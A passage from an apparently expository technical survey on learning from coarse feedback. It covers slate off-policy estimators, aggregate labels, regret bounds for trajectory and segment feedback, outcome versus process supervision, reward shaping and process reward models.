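Its variance can be very large. Suppose the old policy guessed at random in the ten-choice task, and the new policy always picks the right option. A perfect attempt gets a weight of 1,024 and every other attempt gets zero, so the estimate is zero until a perfect attempt is recorded. If the score is the number of correct choices, the estimate averages 10, which is the new policy's true score, but its variance per recorded attempt is 102,300.

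Swaminathan, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation*, weight slots instead. Their *pseudoinverse estimator* assumes that the expected reward of a slate is a sum of separate contributions from its slots, although nobody observes these contributions. If the old policy filled each slot independently, the estimator is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\left(\sum_{j=1}^{\ell}\frac{\pi(s_{ij} \mid x_i)}{\mu(s_{ij} \mid x_i)} - \ell + 1\right),$$

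where $s_{ij}$ is the item in slot $j$. In the example, each right choice has a ratio of 2 and each wrong one a ratio of 0, so an attempt with $S$ right choices gets a weight of $2S - 9$. The estimate still averages 10, but its variance is only 347.5, so it needs about 294 times fewer attempts for the same precision. In general, with $m$ possible items per slot, the required data grow roughly in proportion to $\ell m$ rather than exponentially with $\ell$.

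The yes-or-no score violates the assumption, because no choice has a value of its own. A perfect attempt gets a weight of 11 and occurs once in 1,024 attempts, so the pseudoinverse estimate averages about 0.011, although the new policy's true score is 1. More data can't correct this bias. Whole-slate weighting still gives the right average, with a variance of 1,023.

Real interactions between items are often milder. Swaminathan and colleagues tested the estimators on search-engine records, using two measures of user satisfaction that did not fit the assumption. The pseudoinverse estimator was consistently more accurate than whole-slate weighting. With a moderate amount of data, it was also more accurate than a model trained to predict the reward directly. The test covered only 77 distinct queries and pages of five results.

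They also used the estimator to assign credit, turning ten million simulated page-level rewards into a training target for each document in each slot. A ranking model trained on these targets scored 0.421 on a measure that adds up over slots, against 0.438 for a model trained on 800,000 human relevance labels. On a measure with interactions between slots, it scored 0.321, against 0.311 for the model trained on labels. They note that converting the labels differently might have improved the label-trained model's score on the second measure.

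### Learning which slates to group

Kiyohara, Nomura and Saito (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation of Slate Bandit Policies via Optimizing Abstraction*, weight groups of slates. An *abstraction* assigns each slate to a group, and the estimator uses each policy's probability of picking a slate from that group. Grouping slates adds no bias if all slates in a group have the same expected reward.

Suppose the score is the number of right choices among the first five of the ten. Whole-slate weighting has a variance of 25,575. Grouping attempts by their first five choices reduces it to 775 without adding bias. Grouping them by only the first four reduces it to about 308, but the estimate then averages 4.5 instead of 5. With fewer than about 1,870 recorded attempts, grouping by four choices still has a lower mean squared error than grouping by five, so an abstraction that ignores something relevant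 can be the better one.

Sometimes the right grouping is obvious. A policy that picks five items one after another can produce the same set in 120 orders. If the order doesn't affect the reward, an estimator can weight the set instead of the sequence, as *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proposes.

More often, the relevant differences are unknown, so Kiyohara and colleagues learn the abstraction from the recorded data. They train a model to assign slates to 100 groups that retain information about the slate and its reward. A penalty pushes the groups' weights towards 1, which reduces variance but adds bias. They set the penalty's strength using only the recorded data.

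They tested the method on simulated slates of 4 to 12 slots, where items interacted and only half of the slots affected the reward. In most cases the learned abstraction was the most accurate estimator. It beat even an estimator that was given the slots that affected the reward, because that estimator still had high variance. But in simulations from *Effective Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning in Contextual Combinatorial Bandits* (2024), which proposes a rival method, both the learned abstraction and the pseudoinverse estimator had high bias, while whole-slate weighting had severe variance.

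"Coarse" has two meanings here. In terms of credit, whole-slate weighting, which is unbiased but noisy, is coarse because it treats the entire slate as one unit, and slot weighting is fine. Kiyohara and colleagues call an abstraction coarser when it merges more slates. By that definition, whole-slate weighting is the finest option because it merges none.

### Learning from averaged labels

A similar tradeoff appears in ordinary prediction when a learner sees only group averages. An advertising platform may protect its users' privacy by reporting that 10 per cent of a group installed an app, without saying who did. *Learning from Aggregate responses* (Javanmard, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that knows the features of every example but only the average response of each *bag* of $k$ examples.

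The coarse method compares the learner's average prediction for a bag with the bag's average response, which produces one error signal per bag. The fine method compares each prediction in the bag with that same average, using it as a proxy label for each example. The feedback is equally coarse in both methods.

For linear regression with many examples and features, they derive the bias and variance of both methods. Let $\psi$ be the number of examples per feature, with $\psi > k$, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the noise in each response. If the true coefficients have a squared length of 1, the results are:

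| Method | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Fit each bag's average (coarse) | $0$ | $\dfrac{\sigma^2}{\psi/k - 1}$ |
| Fit each example to its bag's average (fine) | $\left(1-\dfrac{1}{k}\right)\left(1+\dfrac{2-\psi}{k(\psi-1)}\right)$ | $\dfrac{\sigma^2}{k(\psi-1)}$ |

The bias arises because an example's own response makes up only $1/k$ of the average. With unlimited data, the fine method estimates coefficients that are $1/k$ of their true size, which gives a squared bias of $(1-1/k)^2$. REINFORCE also gives every choice the same signal, but it uses the total instead of the average, so it doesn't have this bias.

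Which method predicts better depends on the *signal-to-noise ratio*, here $1/\sigma^2$. With bags of two and four examples per feature, the coarse method has an error of $\sigma^2$. The fine method has a squared bias of $1/3$ and a variance of $\sigma^2/6$, so it is better when

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{\sigma^2}{6} < \sigma^2,$$

which means $\sigma^2 > 0.4$, or a signal-to-noise ratio below 2.5. At a ratio of 1, the errors are 0.5 for the fine method and 1 for the coarse one. At a ratio of 10, they are 0.35 and 0.1.

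The general condition in Javanmard and colleagues is that the fine method is at least as good if and only if

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} \le \frac{(k+1)\psi - k}{(\psi-k)\left(\psi\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)-1+\frac{2}{k}\right)}.$$

This also gives 2.5 in the example. The paper's sentence introducing the condition swaps the two methods, but the inequality is consistent with the bias and variance formulas, which show that noisy data favour the fine method. More data favour the coarse method. With 40 examples per feature instead of four, the threshold falls from 2.5 to about 0.16.

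For squared error, the fine method is equivalent to the coarse one plus a penalty on differences between predictions within a bag, so the learner can move between the two by changing the strength of the penalty. Javanmard and colleagues tried this with a neural network that predicted house prices in Boston. Training without the penalty worked best for bags of 80 homes, the full penalty worked best for bags of 240, and a partial penalty worked best for sizes in between. However, the dataset has only 506 homes, so there were at most two bags of 240.

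Later methods avoid much of this tradeoff by correcting for the other examples in the bag. *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions* (2025) compares several unbiased estimates of the error on individual examples. In a simple test, the variance of two older estimates grew in proportion to the bag size, while that of the new one stayed nearly constant. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the idea to almost any measure of error. The learner still has less to learn from, because 1,000 examples in bags of ten provide only 100 averages.

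*Aggregating Data for Optimal and Private Learning* (2024) analyses the method that gives every example its bag's average label, and finds that the method's error bound is lowest when each bag contains examples with similar expected labels. Sorting the examples by expected label and cutting the list into consecutive runs produces such bags. If the labels are unknown, grouping examples with similar features is a reasonable substitute.

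## What theory proves about one score per episode, segment or step

In a sequential task, unlike a bandit problem, the learner may also have to learn how its actions affect later states. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, show that it can still learn from one total per *episode* (one complete attempt of $H$ steps). Their result requires the total to be a sum of separate step rewards.

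### Recovering step rewards from totals

After each episode, the learner sees which states it visited, which actions it took there, and the sum of the rewards. Each state-action pair has a fixed average reward. An episode that uses one pair three times and another twice therefore gives the equation $3r_1 + 2r_2 = \text{total}$, apart from noise. With enough episodes, the learner can solve for the separate rewards by regression:

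$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_k (d_k \cdot r - Y_k)^2 + \lambda \lVert r \rVert^2.$$

Here $d_k$ counts how often episode $k$ used each pair, $Y_k$ is the episode's total, and $\lambda$ keeps the estimates small while data are scarce. Changing one choice at a time in the ten-choice task and watching the total is a simple case of this estimation method. Practical methods that redistribute an episode's return over its steps replace the table of rewards with a neural network.

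The regression can't tell how much each of two actions contributed to the score if they always occur together in the data. This does no harm if no policy can take one without the other, because the value of every policy then depends only on the sum of their contributions.

The learner also has to explore. Efroni and colleagues analyse an optimistic method, which assumes rewards are as high as the data plausibly allow, and Thompson sampling, which draws plausible rewards at random and follows the best policy for them. Suppose there are $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes, and the learner knows how actions change the state. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most $SAH\sqrt{K}$ for the optimistic method and $(SA)^{3/2}H\sqrt{K}$ for Thompson sampling. With 10 states and 4 actions, the bound for Thompson sampling is about six times as large, but the optimistic method has to solve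 a very hard optimisation problem in every episode. If the learner must also learn how actions change the state, the bound for Thompson sampling becomes $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{K}$.

None of these bounds grows exponentially with the length of the episode, but they rely on the learner seeing its own trajectory. If the learner sees only the total reward and not the states and actions behind it, regret grows exponentially with $H$ in the worst case, according to a 2026 result by Zhuo and colleagues cited in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The bounds also don't apply to REINFORCE. Efroni and colleagues warn that a policy gradient method that uses the total reward as credit can need exponentially many episodes when good behaviour is hard to find by chance.

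### Sums and verdicts for each segment

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divide each episode of $H$ steps into $m$ segments of equal length and give the learner a score at the end of each segment. The feedback can therefore range from one score per episode ($m = 1$) to one per step ($m = H$).

The score takes one of two forms. It can be the sum of the segment's noisy rewards, or it can be a yes-or-no verdict, such as a thumbs up or down from a person watching a clip of a car's driving. The chance of a "yes" is

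$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $x$ is the sum of the average rewards in the segment. Each average reward lies between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$. The goal is still to maximise total reward, and the verdicts are only evidence about it. In the yes-or-no version of the ten-choice task, by contrast, the "yes" is itself the goal.

When the learner sees the sum of rewards in each segment, the number of segments $m$ hardly matters. With known transitions, Du and colleagues prove a regret bound whose main term is $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\sqrt{HK}$, where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The bound depends on $m$ only through a logarithm. Doubling $m$ gives the learner twice as many observations, but each covers half as many steps and so contains less information about the whole episode. These two effects cancel because the learner only needs to know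 which policy has the best total.

This result is compatible with the road network example, where seeing only the total delay multiplied the regret by the number of segments $k$. Part of that factor came from noise that all the segments shared, whereas Du and colleagues assume independent noise at each step. With independent noise, the road-network argument still gives a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, and their bounds don't rule this out. Their lower bound, $\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|HK}$, is smaller than their upper bound by a factor of $\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}$, so finer sums could still reduce the regret by up to that factor.

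Liu and colleagues close this gap for tasks whose rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features. Their upper and lower bounds are both $d\sqrt{HK}$, up to logarithmic factors, for any number of segments. In the worst case, such tasks are therefore about as hard with a reward for every step as with one total for the episode.

### Why verdicts saturate

With yes-or-no verdicts, the regret bounds contain the factor

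$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right).$$

Suppose an episode has 100 steps and $r_{\max} = 0.5$, the values Du and colleagues used in their simulations. With 20 segments of five steps each, the rewards in a segment sum to at most 2.5, which gives a 92.4 per cent chance of a "yes". If one worse action lowers the sum by 0.5, the chance falls to 88.1 per cent, a difference the learner can detect after enough verdicts. With a single verdict for the whole episode, the sum can reach 50, where the chance of a "no" is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. The same worse action still leaves that chance below $10^{-21}$, so the learner gets a "yes" practically every time and can't tell the policy with the worse action from the one without it.

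The factor follows from the slope of $\mu$. If an action changes the sum by a small amount $\Delta$, it changes the chance of a "yes" by about $\mu'(x)\Delta$. The variance of a verdict is $\mu(x)(1-\mu(x))$, which equals $\mu'(x)$. To detect the change, the learner needs a number of verdicts on the order of

$$\frac{\mu'(x)}{(\mu'(x)\Delta)^2} = \frac{1}{\mu'(x)\Delta^2},$$

and for large $x$ this grows in proportion to $e^x$. Regret grows with the square root of this number, so it contains $e^{x/2}$. The largest possible sum over a segment is $x = Hr_{\max}/m$, which gives the factor above.

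With 20 segments the factor is 3.5, and with one segment it is about 72 billion. With a bound that large, the learner would in the worst case learn almost nothing in any realistic number of episodes. The worst case occurs when the rewards in a segment add up to a value far from zero. If good and bad rewards roughly balance, even a long segment can produce an informative verdict.

Shorter segments also have a cost. In the lower bound that Liu and colleagues prove, the exponential factor is multiplied by $\sqrt{m}$:

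| Segments | Steps in each | Exponential factor | Factor times $\sqrt{m}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 72 billion | 72 billion |
| 10 | 10 | 12.2 | 38.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 15.6 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.3 | 12.8 |

The last column is lowest at $m = Hr_{\max}$, which is 50 here. Beyond that point, saturation matters little, but each verdict still adds the noise of a random yes or no, however short the segment. Sums avoid this problem because their noise shrinks along with the segment.

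Simulations by Du and colleagues match the main contrast. They tried between 1 and 100 segments, with 20 runs for each setting. As the number of segments $m$ grew, regret fell rapidly with verdicts, but with sums it stayed almost the same for small $m$ and fell slightly for large $m$. The test with sums used only 3 states, 5 actions and 1,000 episodes because the algorithm is slow.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in episodes of 24 steps with $r_{\max} = 0.1$. The exponential factor there is only 3.3 for one segment and 1.05 for 24, yet regret under verdicts still fell substantially as segments got shorter. Some of that fall is probably because the algorithm adds more random exploration when segments are longer.

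### Equal and unequal segments

Liu and colleagues also let the learner choose where to cut each episode after seeing its states and actions. In their regret bound, a segment of $\ell$ steps adds

$$e^{\ell r_{\max}} + 2 + e^{-\ell r_{\max}}$$

to a sum under a square root. This cost rises faster and faster with length, so for a given number of segments the sum is smallest when all segments are equally long. With $r_{\max} = 0.5$, two segments of 10 steps add 301. Moving the cut so that one has 5 steps and the other 15 raises this to 1,824, because the longer segment costs far more than the shorter one saves.

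In simulations with four and six segments, equal lengths again gave the lowest regret, and regret generally rose as the lengths became more unequal. However, these simulations cut every episode at the same points, so they didn't test cuts fitted to what happened in each episode.

The bound is also worst-case, since it uses the largest sum possible for each segment's length. If the rewards in one stretch are known to be small or to cancel out, a longer segment there might do little harm. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a different algorithm or analysis could benefit from unequal segments.

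### Recorded data and coverage

In the results so far, the learner can choose what to try next. In *offline* reinforcement learning, it must find a good policy from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares offline learning under process supervision, where the records include a reward for every step, with outcome supervision, where they include only each trajectory's total.

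The comparison depends on *coverage*, which measures how well the recorded data represent the behaviour of another policy. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, and let $\mu$ now be the policy that collected the data. The *state-action coverage coefficient* is the largest ratio between the two policies:

$$C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\mu}(s,a)}.$$

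A small value means the data contain many examples of everything $\pi$ does at each step. The *trajectory coverage coefficient* $C_{\text{traj}}$ is the same measure for complete trajectories and can be exponentially larger.

Suppose a learner has records of random guessing in the ten-choice task and wants to evaluate the policy that always chooses correctly. If the state is only which of the ten choices the learner is on, each correct option appears in about half of the records, so $C_{\text{sa}} = 2$. A trajectory of ten correct choices appears on average once in 1,024 attempts, so $C_{\text{traj}} = 1{,}024$.

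Researchers had thought that outcome supervision might require trajectory coverage, since the learner has a score only for whole trajectories. Jia and colleagues prove that state-action coverage is enough. Their method fits step rewards to the totals in one half of the data, fills in the missing rewards in the other half, and then runs any algorithm designed for step rewards. For a policy $\pi$, the error in its estimated value is at most on the order of

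$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of trajectories, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails, and totals lie between 0 and 1. Outcome supervision therefore costs at most a polynomial factor in $H$ more than process supervision.

The proof is difficult because errors can cancel. A fitted reward might be 0.3 too high at one step and 0.3 too low at a later one, which leaves the total correct. The learner might then follow a policy that takes the first step but not the second, and overestimate its total. Jia and colleagues show that this can't happen often if the state contains everything that matters for the future. When many histories lead to the same state, what happens afterward doesn't depend on the history, so later errors can't cancel a different earlier error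 for each one. If the totals are accurate, the summed error up to any frequently visited state must therefore be nearly the same for every history that reaches it. A new policy that visits the same states in different combinations will also get nearly accurate totals.

The proof assumes that the total is a sum of step rewards and that the true reward function is among the candidates. The bound is useful only if $C_{\text{sa}}$ is small, which is a problem for language models. When each token is an action, the state is the entire text so far, so the last state contains almost the whole trajectory. Jia and colleagues point out that state-action coverage is then essentially the same as trajectory coverage. In the ten-choice task, $C_{\text{sa}}$ likewise rises from 2 to 1,024 if the state lists all earlier choices.

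This doesn't prove that outcome supervision is exponentially worse for language models. Process supervision also needs coverage, and these coefficients don't account for similarity between texts. A reward model that generalises between similar texts may need much less coverage than the coefficients imply.

### The exact cost of a total

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how large the polynomial factor is. In their setting, each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so the total can be as high as $H$. Their algorithm needs about $H^4C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. The data need to cover only the best policy well, because the algorithm is pessimistic: it avoids policies whose value the data leave uncertain.

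They also prove that no algorithm can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors. Their hard tasks have only two actions, fully predictable transitions and a coverage coefficient of at most 2, so the extra error comes from replacing separate rewards with one label. The error is $H$ times as large as with process supervision. Because it falls with the square root of the number of trajectories, the learner needs $H^2$ times as many to reach the same error, or 100 times as many for ten steps.

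A rough calculation shows where this factor comes from. With $n$ recorded attempts, a learner can estimate the benefit of one choice to within about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score it uses. Across $H$ choices, these errors can add up to $H\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The value of $\sigma$ is at most about 1 if each choice has its own mark, and about $\sqrt{H}$ if the score is the sum of independent marks. Ren and Xie allow any label between 0 and $H$ that has the right average, so $\sigma$ can be as large as about $H$, for example when a marker reports only 0 or $H$, chosen at random with probabilities that give that average.

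By this calculation, a plain sum of ten independent marks would need only about 10 times as many attempts as separate marks, not 100.

Comparisons between trajectories can replace numerical labels. Ren and Xie's bound has the same dependence on $H$ and coverage when the learner knows only which of two trajectories a person preferred, but its constants depend on the preference model. In a similar bound by Jia and colleagues, the error grows with $e^{2V_{\max}}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total. The cause is again saturation. A person comparing a very good trajectory with a very bad one almost always picks the good one, so the learner finds out little about how much better it is.

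### When success requires every step to be right

The polynomial bounds fail if the label is not a sum. Ren and Xie study an objective that gives a trajectory 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, like the yes-or-no score in the ten-choice task. They prove that any offline learner may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories to do better than a trivial policy, even with predictable transitions and good state-action coverage.

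When a policy guesses at random in the ten-choice task, each right option appears in about half of the attempts. But unless the records include a perfect attempt, every label is zero and nothing in the data distinguishes right options from wrong ones. With thirty choices, only about one attempt in a billion would be perfect. The difficulty is smaller when a better policy collects the data, because a policy that makes each choice correctly 90 per cent of the time would get all ten right in about a third of its attempts.

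This problem would be easy with a separate mark for each step. Good coverage of each choice is therefore not enough for outcome supervision to come close to process supervision. The way the outcome combines the steps must also preserve information about them. Ren and Xie define one coefficient for how much information about the step rewards is lost in the outcome, and another for how much is lost when the learner works backwards from later values to earlier ones. If both are small, a version of their algorithm again needs only polynomially many trajectories.

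### Exploring with only the outcome

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that collect their own data, and allows much more general reward functions than the linear ones above. Its positive result depends on *coverability*, the smallest coverage coefficient a single dataset could have if it had to cover every policy the learner might consider. With coverability $C_{\text{cov}}$, the learner needs about $C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $d$ measures the complexity of the candidate value and reward functions. This is within a factor of about $H$ of the bound for a standard algorithm that receives the reward at every step.

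The algorithm fits step rewards and values jointly, favouring combinations that predict a high return. Chen and colleagues show that fitting the rewards first and exploring afterwards can fail even with unlimited data, because a wrong reward model can keep the learner in a region where new episodes never reveal the mistake. Jia and colleagues' offline method can fit its rewards first because its assumptions already include good coverage.

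If transitions are predictable, the learner doesn't need a separate reward model. Let $Q^*(s_h,a_h)$ be the expected return from taking action $a_h$ at step $h$ and acting optimally afterwards, and let $V^*(s_{h+1})$ be the best expected return from the next state. The difference between them is the reward at step $h$, so the expected total of a trajectory is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[Q^*(s_h,a_h) - V^*(s_{h+1})\big].$$

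The learner can therefore fit a value function directly to the observed totals. Adding a token to a text is also a predictable transition, but coverability must still be small.

Without small coverability, learning from outcome feedback can take exponentially more episodes than learning from process feedback. Chen and colleagues construct tasks with only two steps and known transitions, where each reward depends on a $d$-dimensional quantity in a simple but nonlinear way. About $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough if the learner sees the reward for each step, but any algorithm that sees only the total needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with $d$.

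A simplified example shows how much information a total can lose. Let the first action be a direction in $d$-dimensional space, and let $x$, between $-1$ and $1$, measure how closely it points towards a hidden target. The reward for the first step is $0.25 + 0.25x$, and the reward for the second is $0.25 - 0.25x$ plus a bonus if $x$ is above 0.5. A learner that is given the first reward can find the target by regression after trying about $d$ directions, or more if the rewards are noisy. A learner that is given only the total receives 0.5 almost every time. In 100 dimensions, fewer than one in a million random directions would get the bonus.

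This is consistent with the positive result, because no single dataset can cover so many different directions well. It is also consistent with the results of Efroni and Liu, which assume that rewards are linear. A sum of linear functions is also linear. If two such rewards cancel, they cancel for every action, and there is no hidden bonus to miss.

### Finding one error in a chain

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) studies how much step labels help a *verifier*, a model that only judges reasoning. The verifier reads a chain of $n$ reasoning steps and decides whether it reaches the right answer. It is trained with either a label for each step or only a label for the final answer. With only final labels, evidence that a step was wrong has to come from that step's effect on the outcome, as *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out in a similar setting.

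Guo states that, for a chain of $n$ steps, final labels require $n/\ln n$ times as many examples, up to a constant factor. The formula gives 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The argument uses a family of reasoning models that have the same overall success rate but make more mistakes at one hidden step, which the verifier has to identify.

The bounds in the thesis don't support this ratio. With $T$ examples and a constant $D$ for the complexity of the models, the error is at most $Dn\ln(T/n)/T$ with step labels and at least $Dn\ln(T)/T$ with final labels. These differ only in their logarithms. For 20 steps and 10,000 examples, the bound for final labels is about 1.5 times the bound for step labels, not 6.7 times. In Guo's experiment on competition math problems with an average of 14.3 steps, final labels required 4.8 times as many examples. This is consistent with the formula, which predicts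 5.4, but one measured ratio can't establish how the gap grows with $n$.

A gap of $n/\ln n$ would be compatible with the result of Jia and colleagues, which allows polynomial factors. It would also depend on a condition that Guo calls *chain non-redundancy*, which requires that two models can give the same final answers with the same probabilities while differing in their intermediate steps. If the answers already reveal everything about the intermediate steps, labels for those steps add little information.

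## Reward shaping and step-level reward models

When a task gives only a final score, a designer can add rewards for intermediate progress, which is called *reward shaping*. The learner then gets feedback more often, but the extra rewards rely on the designer's guess about what counts as progress, and the learner may collect them without completing the task.

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), on the 1999 paper of the same name by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, give an example in which a bicycle moves along a row of positions towards a goal. The reward is −1 for each move except the last, which earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still earns −1, so going forward and back again earns 1 in total. If there is no discounting, the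 best policy is to move back and forth forever without reaching the goal.

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell solved the problem by also charging for lost progress. The designer gives each state $s$ a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number that is higher for more promising states. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the bonus

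$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the task's discount factor. If the potential rises by 3 with each position, a move forward earns $-1+3=2$ and a move back earns $-1-3=-4$. Going forward and back costs 2, exactly as it did without the bonus.

The general proof takes two lines. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

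because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential of every final state is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The learner can't influence its starting state, so the bonus changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount. The best policy therefore stays the best, and a policy that was 5 points worse is still 5 points worse.

Dropping the condition on final states can change the learner's goal. Suppose the potential in the ten-choice task is the number of right choices so far, and the real score is yes-or-no. Each right choice earns a bonus of 1. To satisfy the condition, the last step must take back all the bonuses, so an attempt with nine right choices still ends with a total of zero. If the designer lets the learner keep them, the total becomes the number of right choices plus the yes-or-no score. A perfect attempt still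 scores highest, but imperfect attempts now score higher the more right choices they contain.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment. It may still be harmless in others, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the best policies of a given task.

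### What shaping changes

If shaping leaves the ranking of policies alone, it can only affect how the learner finds a good one. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows exactly what it does for Q-learning. This method keeps a table of *Q-values*, which estimate the expected return from taking an action in a state and acting well afterwards. After each step, it moves the entry for that state and action in proportion to an error:

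$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

Wiewiora compares a learner that receives the shaping bonus with one that receives no bonus but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every Q-value in state $s$. Suppose a move costs 1, the potential rises from 3 to 6, there is no discounting, and the first learner's table starts at zero. Its error is $-1+(6-3)+0-0=2$. The second learner's error is $-1+6-3=2$. Both make the same update, so their tables still differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$, and given the same experiences, every later update also matches. Because $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, it doesn't affect which action has the highest Q-value, and both learners choose their next action with the same probabilities under all the usual rules for choosing actions.

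A potential is therefore a first guess at the value function. Wiewiora warns that in tasks where the learner must reach a goal, a guess that starts the Q-values too low can lead to exponentially long searches. Q-values that start too high encourage the learner to try everything and keep the search time polynomial in deterministic environments.

For policy gradients, the bonus acts as a baseline, because the same telescoping sum makes the shaped return from step $t$ onwards equal to the original return minus $\Phi(s_t)$. A good potential therefore reduces the noise without adding bias, but noise from later steps remains. In the ten-choice task scored by the number right, a potential equal to the expected number of right choices still to come turns each mark into the mark minus $p$. If the learner sums the shaped rewards from each choice to the end, each choice's total still includes the luck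 of the later ones. To remove that noise, the learner must also use a shorter horizon.

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, measured how much learning speed varies among reward functions with the same best policy. They generated about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid and found 5,000 with the intended best policy. Q-learning adopted that policy much faster with some of them than with others. Learning tended to be faster with reward functions that let a learner look only a short way ahead and still prefer the right actions.

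They then tested subgoals on a row of 60 positions with the goal at the end. One reward function gave $+1$ at the goal and $-1$ everywhere else. Another raised the reward at every third position to $-0.7$. Although the second gave more frequent feedback, the learner did worse with it. Subgoal rewards that rose towards the goal worked much better than constant ones. When every position had its own reward, a badly chosen set of rewards did much worse than a well-chosen one.

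### Looking less far ahead

*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) uses a guess at the value function to shorten the learner's horizon. The guess, or *heuristic* $h(s)$, might come from recorded data or an earlier policy. The learner trains on the reward

$$\tilde r = r + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,h(s')$$

with a discount factor of $\lambda\gamma$ instead of $\gamma$. At $\lambda = 1$, this is the original task. At $\lambda = 0$, the learner looks only one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything after that, much like the one-step return with a fixed value function. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards matter over roughly 100 steps. A $\lambda$ of 0.9 reduces this to about nine.

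The method amounts to potential-based shaping with the heuristic $h$ as the potential, followed by lowering the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\lambda\gamma$. The shaping bonus still uses $\gamma$, so the potentials no longer cancel, and shaping is no longer guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. If $h$ equals the optimal value function, the optimal policy stays the same for any $\lambda$. Otherwise, a small $\lambda$ can cause bias.

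For example, suppose the original task has no discounting, and two actions lead to rewards of 10 and 8 one step later. The heuristic gives the state before the larger reward a value of only 6, but correctly gives the state before the smaller reward a value of 8. The learner then values the first action at $6(1-\lambda) + 10\lambda = 6 + 4\lambda$ and the second at 8, so it picks the better action only if $\lambda$ is above 0.5.

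Cheng and colleagues therefore raise $\lambda$ towards 1 during training. The learner starts with frequent guidance and finishes on the original task, as in other schedules that move from dense to sparse rewards. Kearns and Singh recommended the opposite, using fewer observed rewards in each return as training proceeds, because their value estimates improved during learning. The heuristic, by contrast, stays fixed, so its errors don't shrink, and the learner needs it less as it collects more data.

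*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* cites similar experience in robotics, where researchers used shaping to train directly on hardware with a discount factor of zero, but had to raise the discount factor when the value function behind the shaping was too inaccurate.

### Learning to score steps

Progress through a written math solution is hard to express as a formula. A *process reward model* is a language model that learns to measure this progress from examples. It reads a problem and part of a solution, then scores the latest step. When developers add these scores to the final reward during training, they are shaping the reward with a learned bonus. An *outcome reward model* scores only the complete solution.

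In an early comparison on school mathematics, Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that outcome feedback led to about the same rate of wrong final answers as process feedback and needed less labelling. But process feedback mattered more for the reasoning behind right answers. Their best methods reduced the share of wrong final answers from 16.8 per cent in earlier work to 12.7 per cent, and the share of right answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0 to 3.4 per cent.

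*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison with a stronger model, GPT-4, on harder competition problems. People labelled each step as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake, producing 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. GPT-4 then wrote many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the process reward model picked one with the right answer for 78.2 per cent of the problems. On a separate set of recent science and mathematics exam questions, it picked a right answer 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for the outcome reward model and 61.3 per cent for choosing the most common answer.

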